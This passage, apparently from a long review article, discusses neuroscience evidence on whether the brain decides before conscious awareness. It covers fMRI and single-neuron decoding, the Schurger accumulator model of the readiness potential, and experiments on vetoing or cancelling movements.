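Both options occur five times, but S follows A in three cases out of five, and A follows S in three out of four. An observer who guesses at the first choice and then always predicts a switch will be right 65% of the time on average, without any brain scan. In an earlier study by two of the critics, a classifier that used only people's previous responses predicted their next one in similar choice tasks with accuracies of 61.6% and 64.1%.

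In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (2014), Soon, Allefeld and colleagues conceded much of the point about behaviour. In their data, the previous choice predicted the next with about 62–64% accuracy, helped by small overall preferences for one option. They estimated the unpredictability of the choices at 0.95 bits per trial, compared with 1 bit for perfectly random choices. The difference of 0.05 bits is more than the 0.03 bits of information in a forecast with 60% accuracy. An observer would have predicted choices at least as well from people's previous button presses as from their brain scans.

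They denied, however, that the decoder was reading the last choice. Their first argument was that the link between successive choices is too weak. Suppose the last choice predicts the next with accuracy *q*, and a decoder reads the last choice with accuracy *r*. It will then predict the next choice correctly if both steps are right or both are wrong:

accuracy = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

With *q* = 0.63, the decoder would need an *r* of about 0.88 to reach 60% accuracy. Averaging over a run changes the exact figure, but the previous choice should still have been far easier to decode than the next one.

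The team checked this prediction with the data from 2008 and 2013. They kept the brain patterns and relabelled each with the choice the person had made on the previous trial. If the critics were right, accuracy should have gone up. Instead, the decoder found no information about the choice in any of the predictive regions, and in the seconds before the decision it did significantly worse than with the original labels. The original accuracy had also increased with time since the previous trial, whereas a fading trace should have made it decrease.

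This is strong evidence against a lingering record of the last press, but weaker evidence against a bias that depends on earlier choices. After several left presses, someone may feel drawn to the right, and the brain state behind that pull would predict the next press without being a record of the last one. Lages and colleagues had recommended running the decoder separately on trials that followed each type of response, which would remove much of this influence. Soon and colleagues thought that neighbouring trials must have some causal link, since choices don't arise from nothing.

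### Single neurons before the urge to move

Electrodes inside the brain avoid the delay of the blood response. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports recordings from 12 patients with epilepsy who performed Libet's clock task on a laptop, pressing a key instead of flexing a wrist. On average, the patients reported feeling the urge to press 193 ms before the keypress.

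The electrodes picked up 1,019 "units", of which 323 were single neurons and 696 were signals that mixed the firing of several neighbouring neurons. The medial frontal lobe, which includes the SMA, contained 760 of the units, and the rest were in the temporal lobe. The researchers compared each unit's firing in the last 400 ms before the reported urge with a baseline period from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before it. In the medial frontal lobe, 128 units (17%) changed their firing rate, with 55 speeding up and 73 slowing down. In the temporal lobe, only 8% of units changed their rate.

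In the headline result, a decoder using 256 units from the SMA and pre-SMA predicted the coming urge with more than 80% accuracy 700 ms before the time at which patients reported feeling it. The decoder only had to decide whether a single 400 ms window of firing came from the time being tested, such as 700 ms before the urge, or from the start of the baseline period, about 2.5 seconds before the urge. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to about 0.28 of a bit, but this is information about how close the urge was, not about which key the patient would press, and most patients had only one key.

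Fried and colleagues pooled the 256 SMA units from different patients and sessions, aligned the recordings to the reported urge, and analysed them as if they came from one population. What they describe as a single trial was therefore a composite of different movements by different people. Neurons in the same brain often fluctuate together, and recording more of them doesn't average out this shared noise. Pooling across patients removes it, which can make prediction look easier than it is. In the one session that they analysed on its own, 37 units recorded together gave an accuracy of 73% at 500 ms before the urge, when the best individual unit gave almost 60%. A pooled set of 512 units gave nearly 90% at the same moment. Some of that difference may come from the extra information in a larger number of neurons, but 73% is the better guide to how well anyone could predict a real movement from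 these recordings.

As with the readiness potential, a gradual rise in the average could hide sudden jumps on single trials. The researchers fitted a curve to each trial and found both gradual changes and jumps. They also could not establish whether the neurons were tracking the urge or the keypress, because the two were so close together in time that the start of the firing change correlated about equally with both (0.48 and 0.49 on average).

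In a further analysis, the decoder moved along the recording in steps of 100 ms to detect when the urge had arrived. It missed only 2% of urges and placed them on average 152 ms earlier than the patients did, with a standard deviation of 370 ms. But every recording it searched contained an urge, because each ran from 3.5 seconds before one to 1 second after it. The same selection problem affects the averaged readiness potential.

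Three patients could choose which hand to use. Some of their neurons fired more before one hand moved than before the other, and a decoder predicted the hand well above chance. A decoder trained to detect the urge from right-hand presses also worked on left-hand ones, so part of the activity indicated an upcoming movement regardless of hand. Three patients and 83 units are too few to establish how early the brain selects a hand.

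### Parietal neurons and the decision to take part

Research with paralysed people has allowed recordings from other brain areas. In *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (2022), Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning movements, in two people who had lost the use of their arms and legs. On each trial, a cue told the participant to shrug a shoulder or try to squeeze a hand. The participant chose when to act and later reported when they had felt the urge.

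Parietal activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge. The rise was visible in the combined activity of many neurons on individual trials and had much the same shape as in the average, which answers one of the doubts about Fried and colleagues' data. It was also more closely tied to the movement than to the urge. Because the time between the two varied, the researchers could align the recordings to each and see which gave the more consistent pattern. Every type of neuron either followed the movement better or showed no difference. This suggests that the rise is part of producing the movement, and that awareness of the urge depends on something else. One weakness is that muscle recordings time a movement more precisely than a clock report times an urge. The researchers ran a control analysis for this but did not consider the question settled.

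They then traced the activity back and found that the neurons had first responded much earlier, when the cue indicated which movement to make. To test whether this response depended on a decision to take part, they let one participant, N.S., skip trials. She had to decide before the cue appeared, and she took part in 65% of 286 trials. The neurons encoded the cued movement when she had decided to take part, but this activity was absent or quickly died away when she had decided to skip.

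Aflalo and colleagues concluded that the important decision is the one to perform the task, and that activity just before the urge carries it out. Deecke had made a similar complaint about Libet's experiment, and this study adds evidence from neurons. The evidence shows that parietal planning depends on an earlier choice that N.S. was aware of making, but not that she consciously chose when to make each movement, which was the subject of Libet's claim.

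In a third experiment, N.S. freely chose which of three movements to make and when to make it. The decoder could predict her next movement at about the time she was making the current one, which was at least 1.9 seconds ahead when she left long pauses. The researchers had asked her to avoid repeated sequences, so her habits might have made the next movement predictable, as Lages and colleagues had warned about the scans. But the decoder could still predict it after the researchers removed the activity that the current movement could explain. N.S. did not report when she made these choices, so the researchers could only presume that the early activity came before she was aware of them.

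### Motor cortex and the felt intention

The primary motor cortex is the last stage in the brain before commands go to the muscles. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, recorded from 96 electrodes in the hand area of this region in a 27-year-old man with a spinal injury. When he tried to close his hand, a decoder detected the attempt and electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles closed it for him. This let the researchers separate intentions from movements, which occur too close together in healthy people. On some trials they closed his hand when he had not intended it. On others they left the stimulation off, so he intended to close his hand but it did not close.

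On the trials with an intention but no movement, average firing began to increase 14 ms after the time he reported for the intention. To test how precise this timing was, the researchers added random errors to his reports. The response persisted with errors of up to about 120 ms, so they concluded that motor cortex firing coincides with the felt intention to within that margin. In the SMA and neighbouring areas, Fried and colleagues had found changes about 700 to 1,500 ms before the felt intention.

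Whether the activity came before the reported intention depends on how one measures it. Simple averages began to rise at the reported intention, but Noel and colleagues also found patterns across all the electrodes that preceded it by 200–300 ms. The movement decoder's output already differed between intended and unintended movements 1,100 ms before the hand closed. The firing of eight out of 66 neurons correlated with when the participant reported the intention, while about three would do so by chance at the researchers' threshold.

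The reported times may also be biased. The man reported his hand movements as happening about 455 ms before they did, perhaps because of his injury or long use of the device. If his reports of intention contained a similar error, the apparent coincidence would be off by almost half a second. Adding random errors does not test for a constant error like this. Noel and colleagues acknowledged the bias and stressed that the findings come from one unusual person and need confirmation.

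### Predictions made live

Researchers made all the forecasts of choices in the 2008 and 2011 scanner experiments after the fact. They already knew when each press had happened and aligned the data to it. They also trained the decoder on runs recorded both before and after the run they tested it on. A live decoder has only the data recorded so far, and it has to handle long periods when no press is about to happen.

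Those quiet periods can produce many false alarms. A decoder that examines consecutive 400 ms windows might catch 80% of the windows just before an urge and wrongly flag 20% of the others. Fried and colleagues' patients felt the urge on average about 6 seconds into a trial, or after roughly 15 windows, 14 of them too early. The decoder would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 2.8 false ones per trial, so only about 22% of its alarms would come just before an urge. A stricter rule would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss some urges or detect them later.

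N.S. experienced something like this while playing a virtual piano through a decoder that read her parietal activity. She sometimes reported that "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it". Aflalo and colleagues found the probable cause in their recordings, where planning activity alone could push a standard decoder over its threshold before she intended to move. This early activity came from a definite plan, but treating it as the intention to move produced notes too soon. When Aflalo and colleagues designed a decoder that accounted for the usual course of this activity, its output lined up with the intended moment.

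Fundação BIAL's *Predicting your decision while you make up your mind* reports on a project that used EEG and electrodes inside the brain to predict the content of actions in real time. The project was more successful with arbitrary choices than with deliberate ones. In *Is motor-cortical neuronal activity during movement preparation hard-wired or under conscious control?*, Maoz (2025) described work on how far four people with electrodes in the motor and somatosensory cortex could control the activity that leads up to a movement.

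A related talk, the Weizmann Institute's *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*, addressed that question with a live system that responded to people's brain activity while they competed. They had only a limited ability to control their motor cortex, even when doing so would have helped them win. The system could reliably decode their commitment to act about 250 ms before the movement, when they reported already being aware of their decision. The talk abstract gives little detail for judging this result, and the order of events again depends on people's reports. If the result holds up, the signal that reliably marks commitment comes after awareness, while the signals that come before awareness predict poorly or need favourable conditions to predict well. The late-decision account would lead us to expect this pattern.

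## Modelling the readiness potential as random fluctuation

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that chance fluctuations can carry brain activity much of the way to the threshold for movement. Libet's team had thought that something must push activity towards that threshold when the readiness potential begins. On the 2012 account, activity in the brain's motor system drifts up and down all the time. Someone who has to move soon, but has no reason to prefer one moment over another, moves when the activity happens to drift high enough. When researchers average the seconds before many such movements, the chance rises look like preparation.

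### A leaky accumulator

Perception researchers often model decisions with an accumulator, which adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. A driver in fog, for instance, may glimpse a dark shape several times before being sure enough that it is a car to brake. Libet's participants had no evidence about when to move, so Schurger and colleagues replaced the evidence with random noise and a weak constant input. Their accumulator also leaks faster as its total rises, just as a bath with the plug out drains faster when the water is higher.

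The model starts each trial with activity *x* at zero and updates it every millisecond:

*x*(next) = *x* + (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here Δ*t* is the time step of 0.001 seconds, and *ξ* is a new random number at every step, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When *x* reaches the threshold *β*, the model commits to a movement. The other terms are:

| Symbol | Name | Role | Value |
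|---|---|---|---|
| *I* | drift | constant push, representing the pressure to move reasonably soon | 0.11 |
| *k* | leak | rate at which activity drains away | 0.5 |
| *c* | noise scale | size of the random pushes | 0.1 |
| *β* | threshold | level that triggers the movement | 0.298 |

Over one millisecond, the noise is much larger than the drift. The drift adds 0.00011, while the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.003. Over a full second, the two are roughly equal because the random pushes partly cancel while the drift accumulates. Ignoring the leak, the drift adds 0.11 in that time and the noise typically adds or subtracts about 0.1.

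Without noise, activity would rise until the leak balanced the drift. This happens when *I* = *kx*, so it would level off at

*I*/*k* = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22

which is below the threshold of 0.298. The drift alone would therefore never produce a movement. With noise, activity fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*) = 0.1, so the threshold is only 0.78 standard deviations above the long-run mean. If nothing happened at the threshold, activity would be above it about 22% of the time. Crossing it is an ordinary event, and noise determines when it happens.

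### Why averaging backwards produces a ramp

A coin can show what happens to random data when researchers average only the stretches that ended in a movement. Suppose that somebody flips a fair coin five times, moving up one step for heads (H) and down one step for tails (T). Of the 32 possible sequences, seven reach +3. Four of these begin with three heads, so they reach +3 on the third flip whatever comes next. The other three get there on the fifth flip. The table shows their positions on the flips leading up to +3:

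| Route to +3 | Sequences | Three flips before | Two before | One before | On arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| THHHH | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| HTHHH | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| HHTHH | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | **7** | **0.29** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

The average climbs steadily to +3, although the coin was fair on every flip. The average position across all 32 sequences is zero after every flip. The ramp appears because we kept only the sequences that reached +3 and lined them up at the moment they did.

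The shape of the curve is clearer in longer walks. For walks that take very many flips to reach +3, the average positions on the six flips before arrival, counting backwards, are 2, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.38 and −0.75. The curve is steep near the end and flatter further back, much like a readiness potential turned upside down.

The accumulator's leak determines how far back the ramp extends, because it controls how quickly the effect of past pushes fades. With *k* = 0.5, activity at one moment correlates at about 0.61 with activity a second earlier and 0.37 with activity two seconds earlier. A moment of high activity therefore tends to follow a second or two of fairly high activity.

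This may explain why crayfish show a similar build-up of neural activity for one to two seconds before they spontaneously start walking. Schurger's team suggested that such slow fluctuations occur throughout the animal kingdom, and that if they help trigger an animal's movements, aligning recordings to those movements would reveal a ramp.

### Fitting the model to people

To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people do Libet's task 50 times each, pressing a button with the thumb instead of flexing the wrist. They chose the drift, leak and threshold that best reproduced how long people waited before pressing. They then kept these values fixed, inverted the model's average path to the threshold, and compared it with the readiness potential of the 14 people who had one.

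The two curves matched closely from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the press, with an *r*² of 0.96. The team ended the comparison at 0.15 seconds because brain activity then becomes stronger on the side that controls the moving hand, which they took as a sign that the brain was already carrying out the movement.

Choosing the parameters to match waiting times made this a harder test than fitting the brain signal directly, and nearby parameter values gave a worse fit. But any two smooth curves that rise towards the same moment will correlate strongly, so an *r*² of 0.96 doesn't rule out other explanations of the ramp.

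### Clicks at unpredictable moments

In the model, activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, even when nobody is about to move. A person who suddenly has to move should therefore respond faster when activity is already high. Schurger and colleagues tested this with a version of the task they called *Libetus interruptus*. Participants waited to press the button as before, but on some trials a click sounded at a random moment and they had to press at once.

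The team compared the fastest third of each person's responses to the clicks with the slowest third. In the half second before the click, the EEG at the electrodes that showed the readiness potential was more negative on the fast trials. People could not have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come.

Some people might have been about to press anyway when the click came. The researchers had asked them to say "coincidence" if this happened, and excluded those trials, which made up 4% of the total. They also removed trials with extreme voltages, and argued that clicks would coincide with unconscious preparation about as rarely. Fast responses were no more common late in a trial than early, so a general increase in readiness during the wait can't explain the difference. Oddly, the drift before responses of middling speed was nearly as large as before fast ones,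 so mainly the slowest third stood out.

The click experiment supports the idea that slow changes in brain activity affect how quickly people can move, but it doesn't establish that these changes are random. Schurger and colleagues wrote that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity with no goal, but that their study "does not prove that this possibility is in fact the case".

### What each account says about the reported decision time

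On the early-decision account, the brain decides when the readiness potential begins, so its defenders have to explain why people become aware of the decision only hundreds of milliseconds later. On the late-decision account, there is no decision to be aware of until activity crosses the threshold, which Schurger and colleagues place about 150 ms before the button press. Their participants' average W, the reported time of awareness, was −152 ms.

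They add that Libet's students could time a pulse on the skin to within about 50 ms, and ask why people should be much worse at timing their own decisions. If the decision comes late, there is no need to assume that they are. But the close match between −150 and −152 ms is partly luck, because W varies a lot between experiments and the errors in clock reports are uncertain.

The late-decision account removes the long gap between decision and awareness on which Libet's argument relied, but it does not show that the conscious decision causes the movement. The threshold crossing might cause the urge, the urge might help cause the crossing, or they might be the same event. Schurger and colleagues say that their model does not address the urge or its relation to the brain's decision.

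If the early part of the readiness potential is only fluctuation, people may have little to notice while it is happening. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, concluded that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. They explain people's answers to probes during the wait by proposing that people have some inner access to the state of a noisy accumulator. Their conclusion about awareness fits poorly with the typing experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which the drift was stronger when people said they were about to type. But the tasks differed, and if people can partly sense the accumulator, their answers could be linked to the drift in some tasks.

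### How much of the work does noise do?

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argued that many researchers had misread the model and that its supporters had sometimes misdescribed it. Schurger's team had described an accumulator "fed solely with internal physiological noise", and later summaries often left out the constant push. But with the published values, the model needs both the noise and the push. Bogler and colleagues thank Schurger for helping them as an "adversarial partner".

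Bogler and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials and added up what each source contributed by the time activity reached the threshold. On average, the constant push contributed 0.7 and the noise contributed zero. The leak removed about 0.4, which left activity at the threshold of 0.298. The noise helped raise activity on short trials, but on long trials it mostly held activity back until it raised it slightly at the end. They concluded that the constant push is the dominant input.

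The average of zero is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because pushes that are equally likely to go up or down average out to zero over many trials in almost any model of this kind, even one where movements depend heavily on noise. Bogler and colleagues agree that, within the model, only the noise can explain why one wait lasts 4 seconds and another 14. The constant push explains why people move within a reasonable time.

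They also objected to the common description of the model as having two stages, in which the push first brings activity near the threshold and the noise then carries it across. In their simulations, 52.7% of movements came within the first 5 seconds, while average activity was still climbing towards its long-run level. In a version that Schurger published in 2018, the push alone would carry activity across the threshold. That version has *I* = 0.1, *k* = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256, so activity without noise would level off at 0.167.

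These points affect when we should say the brain decides. If the push is just the background pressure of the instructions, the decision about when to move comes when the signal crosses the threshold. But Bogler and colleagues suggest that the push could also be an intention to move that builds up gradually, so the noise would only vary the timing, as it does in most human actions. The model's equation is the same under both interpretations.

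They then showed that a model with no noise during the wait can produce much the same data. In the *linear ballistic accumulator*, the brain randomly draws a starting level *a* and a rate of increase *v* at the beginning of each trial, and activity then rises in a straight line. It reaches the threshold after

*T* = (*β* − *a*)/*v*

For example, if activity starts at zero and triggers a movement when it reaches a threshold of 1, the movement comes after 5 seconds at a rate of 0.2 per second and after 10 seconds at 0.1. This is an early-decision model because the timing is settled as soon as the trial begins. It still fits the readiness potential well, and it predicts faster responses to clicks when activity is higher.

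Schurger's team did not find faster responses to later clicks, but this does not rule out a steady rise. The trials that last long enough for a late click are mostly those with a slow rise, which can cancel the effect of the extra time the signal has had to rise. Therefore, neither the fit nor the click experiment distinguishes between the two models.

Some evidence from animals favours an early influence. Bogler and colleagues discuss an experiment in which rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Some neurons in a motor area predicted how long a rat would wait, but mostly around or before the start of the trial. If fluctuations during the wait determined when the rat gave up, we would expect the prediction to improve as that moment approached. The early signal might instead reflect how long the rat expected to have to wait.

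The noise in the model may be truly random, or it may represent ordinary brain processes that the modellers can't measure. In the second case, some of the noise might be an unconscious preference for moving now. Nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations on individual trials and followed them to a movement. Bogler and colleagues consider the choice between the early-decision and late-decision accounts unsettled.

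### Evidence that the signal reflects planning

Travers, Friedemann and Haggard (2020), in *The Readiness Potential reflects expectation, not uncertainty, in the timing of action*, had people learn the best time to act by trial and error. The participants guessed at first, and later knew in advance when they would act. The readiness potential grew as they learned, which suggests that it reflects planning and anticipation. It should have been larger at the beginning if it reflected freedom from outside constraints, and it should not have depended on whether people had a plan if it came only from noise and a fixed push.

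In *Distinct motor preparatory signals correlate with coarse vs fine control*, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2026) separated planning to act at a precise time from planning to act soon. Their 25 participants played farmers who had to harvest a plant at a target time, which varied by block of trials from 2.25 to 7.25 seconds after planting. The reward rule was strict about timing in some blocks and forgiving in others. For example, when the target was 2.25 seconds, harvesting 300 ms late gave a 23% chance of a reward under the strict rule and a 69% chance under the forgiving one.

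The readiness potential did not depend on how long people waited on average, but it was steeper when they had developed a precise plan. The strength of 13–30 Hz brain rhythms over the motor cortex, however, started higher on trials with long waits and fell to about the same level by the time people acted, as if the brain had set how far the signal started from a fixed threshold.

An accumulator can accommodate these results, though they are hard to reconcile with a constant input. Simulations by Seghezzi and colleagues suggest that acting at the right time may involve a stronger input to the accumulator. In the 2012 model, raising *I* from 0.11 to anything above 0.149 would take the long-run level past the threshold, so activity would reach it without help from noise. The same mechanism could therefore produce both planned and unplanned movements, with noise mattering less as the plan becomes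 more definite. Libet's participants were told not to plan, so their readiness potential might still have come largely from noise.

The signal may also reflect what people expect to happen after they move. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press buttons at their own pace in three conditions that varied how predictable the sensory result was. They concluded that the readiness potential carries a detailed prediction of that result. An averaged EEG signal can combine several processes, so this prediction could add to a ramp produced by random fluctuations. But if the readiness potential simply reflected planning, we would expect it before all voluntary choices, and Maoz and colleagues found no clear sign of it before deliberate ones.

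Schurger co-authored a study whose results fit his model poorly. If the readiness potential comes from ongoing fluctuations, similar events should also appear when no movement follows. The team used the average readiness potential as a template and searched for matches in background EEG. They found many, but the matches were equally common when people were not allowed to act, and those with the right shape over time tended to have the wrong distribution over the scalp. The team also found matches in artificial noise. They concluded that the matches were false positives and that the readiness potential may be specific to voluntary action.

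The science blogger Neuroskeptic (2019), in *The Ghost of Libet Returns*, was not fully convinced, because the similarity to the template rose only slightly even just before real movements. If the method barely detects the readiness potential when it should be present, failing to detect it at other times is poor evidence that it is absent. The template may also have been the wrong thing to look for, because if the smooth curve is a product of averaging, as in the coin example, individual fluctuations need not resemble it.

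### Slow ramps in networks of neurons

The accumulator is a single fluctuating number, and its equation doesn't explain how neurons could produce those fluctuations. Neurons fire in pulses lasting about a millisecond, while the fluctuations last a second or more. In 2024, modellers addressed this with a simulated network of spiking neurons arranged in clusters. The clusters competed, so one tended to become active at the expense of the others, and slow-acting synapses kept that activity going. The network spontaneously produced ramps that began about two seconds before activity crossed a threshold.

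In this network, neurons that ramp up together belong to the same cluster, so their firing should already be correlated before the ramp begins. The modellers confirmed this prediction in recordings of single neurons from the human medial frontal cortex. The result supports the mechanism because it concerns a period that the model was not built to explain. It is weaker evidence about when the decision occurs, because neurons with shared connections would probably also fire together if the decision came at the start of the ramp.

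Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, simulated six areas of the human frontal and temporal lobes, with learning rules and connections based on the brain. They counted a spontaneous burst of activity in a learned circuit as a decision to act. The model's waiting times were statistically indistinguishable from people's, and its average build-up resembled the readiness potential. On individual trials, activity sometimes rose without setting off a full burst, as the late-decision account requires. Like the 2012 model, it shows that noise could produce the signal in a realistic network.

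### Comparing movements with matched periods of waiting

A more direct way to avoid the selection effect is to include periods that did not end in a movement. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026), in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, recorded EEG from 15 people watching a slideshow of nature photographs. On manual trials, people pressed a button whenever they wanted the next picture. On automatic trials, the picture changed by itself after a delay drawn from that person's waiting times on manual trials. They knew at the start of each trial which type it was. The researchers trained a decoder to identify the trial type from half-second stretches of EEG.

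In the average over manual trials, a slow negative drift began 0.5 to 1.1 seconds before the press, depending on how the researchers measured its onset. But the decoder's AUC stayed close to chance until about 100 ms before the press, then climbed steeply to 0.87 just after it. When the researchers trained the decoder to distinguish the moments before a press from an earlier part of the same trials, as Fried and colleagues had done with single neurons, it appeared to succeed at least a second sooner. It also appeared to succeed on simulated noise that contained no information about movement. Comparing a period with an earlier one from the same trial can make a decoder seem to predict a movement when it has only detected a slow drift.

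Jeay-Bizot and colleagues took their results to support the late-decision account. The journal's reviewers praised the design but were more cautious about the conclusion, which relies on the decoder's failure to find an early difference. With only 15 people, the study might have missed a small early difference, and the AUC seemed to rise slightly above chance before the last 100 ms. One reviewer also noted that the two conditions differ in whether people moved, so the results provide little evidence about intention itself.

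This test is also hard to use to choose between the accounts, because the late-decision account predicts some early difference too: manual trials end when activity reaches the threshold, and automatic trials do not. If the decoder could not detect that difference, it might also have missed an early commitment. The result counts most heavily against a strong, consistent signal of commitment in the EEG half a second or more before the movement. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues acknowledge that individual neurons could still carry an earlier signal, and suggest repeating the comparison with electrodes inside the brain.

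## Deciding not to move, and cancelling a movement already under way

Researchers have studied people who decide not to move, or who abandon a movement they were preparing, to test two predictions about the readiness potential. If it meant that a movement was coming, it should not also appear before people decide to stay still. If its onset started an unstoppable process, people should be unable to cancel the movement after that point. Averages that include only completed movements can't test either prediction.

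### Libet's evidence for a veto

Libet thought that the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously, but he argued in *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999) that consciousness can still veto them in the short time between the urge and the movement.

Libet's students had sometimes reported urges that they suppressed. A suppressed urge produces no muscle signal to align the EEG with, so Libet had people veto a movement at a known time. New Humanist's *Bad news for free will* describes how they had to prepare to flex when the clock reached an agreed position, but veto the movement 100 to 200 ms before that. Their EEG showed a ramp although they didn't move.

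This is weak evidence for a veto, because people received both instructions together and knew from the start that they would not flex. They may never have intended to flex, only imagined it, and researchers have also recorded readiness potentials before imagined movements. The ramp is better evidence about the readiness potential itself, since it appeared in people who had no plan to complete the movement.

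### Deciding whether to tap after a tone

In 2010, Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller published an experiment in which, according to New Scientist (2012), volunteers heard a tone and then decided whether to tap on a keyboard. The readiness potential was present whether or not they chose to tap, which suggested that it did not represent preparation to move.

The main objection is that the tone changes the task. People who may have to tap after a tone have a reason to get ready on every trial, even those where they then decide not to tap. The EEG also drifts negative when people wait for a cue, and this signal, known as the *contingent negative variation*, could be mistaken for a readiness potential. Libet's students had no tone to wait for, so the signal before their movements may have been different.

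The objection is a better defense of the idea that the readiness potential reflects preparation than of the idea that it reflects a decision. If Trevena and Miller's volunteers prepared to tap on every trial but often kept still, preparing did not commit them to tapping. But a signal that appears before both choices could still differ in size between them, and so give some information about which one is coming.

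### A duel with a computer

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can stop after the readiness potential has begun. Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, describes the experiment in full, which the team called a "duel game". Each person sat with one foot in front of a pedal. When a circle on a screen turned green, they waited two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they wanted, unless the circle turned red. They earned a bonus for pressing before any red light, and for waiting longer. A sensor on the calf detected the start of each movement, on average 316 ms before the pedal went down.

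In stage I, the red light came at random times. The team trained a classifier on the presses from this stage to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before a trial began. It performed near chance for two of the 12 participants, whose readiness potentials were weak, so the team continued with the other ten.

In stage II, the computer ran the classifier on the latest 1.2 seconds of EEG every 10 ms and turned the circle red as soon as the output crossed a threshold. Participants didn't know that anything had changed. Before stage III, the team told them that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable. In 40% of the trials in stages II and III, the computer recorded its prediction without showing the red light. The other trials ended as follows:

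| Outcome | Stage I (random light) | Stage II (live prediction) | Stage III (trying to be unpredictable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Started to move after the red light but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Did not move after the red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Participants almost never moved if the red light came more than 200 ms before the calf muscle would have become active. When it came within those last 200 ms, they began to move but could often stop before pressing the pedal. In most of the presses they failed to stop, the light came after the muscle became active. Schultze-Kraft therefore describes two points of no return, one about 200 ms before the movement starts and another during the movement, after which people can't avoid completing it.

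On trials without a red light, many of the computer's predictions came more than 200 ms before the movement. The lack of movements after early red lights therefore suggests that people cancelled movements the computer had detected at this stage.

### What the 200 milliseconds measure

People need time to react to a red light, so the estimate is the latest time at which a warning helps. It is not necessarily the time at which the brain can no longer stop. Suppose that stopping takes a time *R* after the light appears, and that the command to move takes a time *D* to travel from the motor cortex to the muscle. To prevent any movement, the light must then appear at least

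*R* + *D*

before the muscle becomes active. Schultze-Kraft cites values of about 200 ms for *R* and 25 ms for *D*, which add up to 225 ms. We would therefore expect a limit of roughly this size even if the brain could cancel the movement until the moment it sent the command. Schultze-Kraft also explains the limit by reaction time, but concludes that the brain has a final stage in which a movement can't be stopped. The timing doesn't require such a stage.

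Other methods give somewhat different figures. *Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* (2019) cites an estimate of about 130 ms by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who played sounds at random moments and asked people to stop if they were about to move. The limit probably also varies from one movement to the next in the same person. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports that people can halt a movement that has partly started, as long as muscle activity or the change in force stays below a certain level.

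This variation matters for devices that act on brain signals. In *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) describe a system that detects a driver's intention to brake in an emergency. They estimate that it could save about 130 ms in a simulator, or 3.66 metres at 100 km/h. But they warn against triggering critical actions this way, because it may be impossible to tell on a single occasion whether the person could still have changed their mind. For example, a driver might start to brake and then see that swerving is safer.

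### Had the brain already decided to move?

In the strongest version of the early-decision account, the movement must follow once the readiness potential begins, which Schultze-Kraft compares to a row of falling dominoes. The duel is good evidence against this version, but weaker evidence against the claim that the brain had decided to move and then changed course, because new information, such as a red light, can reverse a commitment. Schultze-Kraft accepts that the data can't show whether the decision came 1,000 ms or 200 ms before the movement.

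It is also unclear how many movements people cancelled. In about a third of live trials, the light turned red and the person did not move. Some of these trials were presumably false alarms. The EEG drift could not separate false alarms from cancellations, because the classifier had picked out both kinds of trial by that drift. Certain brain rhythms also weaken before and during movement, so the team trained a second classifier to detect this weakening just before the red light.

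The second classifier found signs of preparation in 50.5% of cases when the light had come at random, which is chance level. The figure was 58.9% for live trials without any movement, and about 65% for live trials where people did start to move. If we assume that cancelled movements look like real ones and false alarms look like random moments, slightly more than half of the trials without movement were cancellations:

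(58.9 − 50.5) / (65.5 − 50.5) ≈ 0.56

The assumption is crude, because in many of the trials with movement the person was already moving when the light came. Preparation also doesn't show that the person had made a decision that could be cancelled. On the late-decision account, activity could have been high on some of these trials without reaching the threshold.

Participants could stop their movements but could not hide their readiness potentials, which had the same shape in stage III as before. The computer also predicted their movements just as often. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, people saw the size of their readiness potential after every movement and tried to make it smaller, but the paper reports no evidence that they succeeded. The readiness potential may therefore be an involuntary part of making a voluntary movement, even though its onset doesn't force the movement to happen.

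### Brain activity before holding back

The people in the duel stopped because a light turned red, whereas Libet's veto was supposed to come from the person. *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) studied choices to hold back by having people respond to coloured cues. One colour meant they should press a key as fast as possible, another meant they should pause as briefly as possible before pressing, and a third let them choose between the two. A fourth meant they should not press, which kept them attentive.

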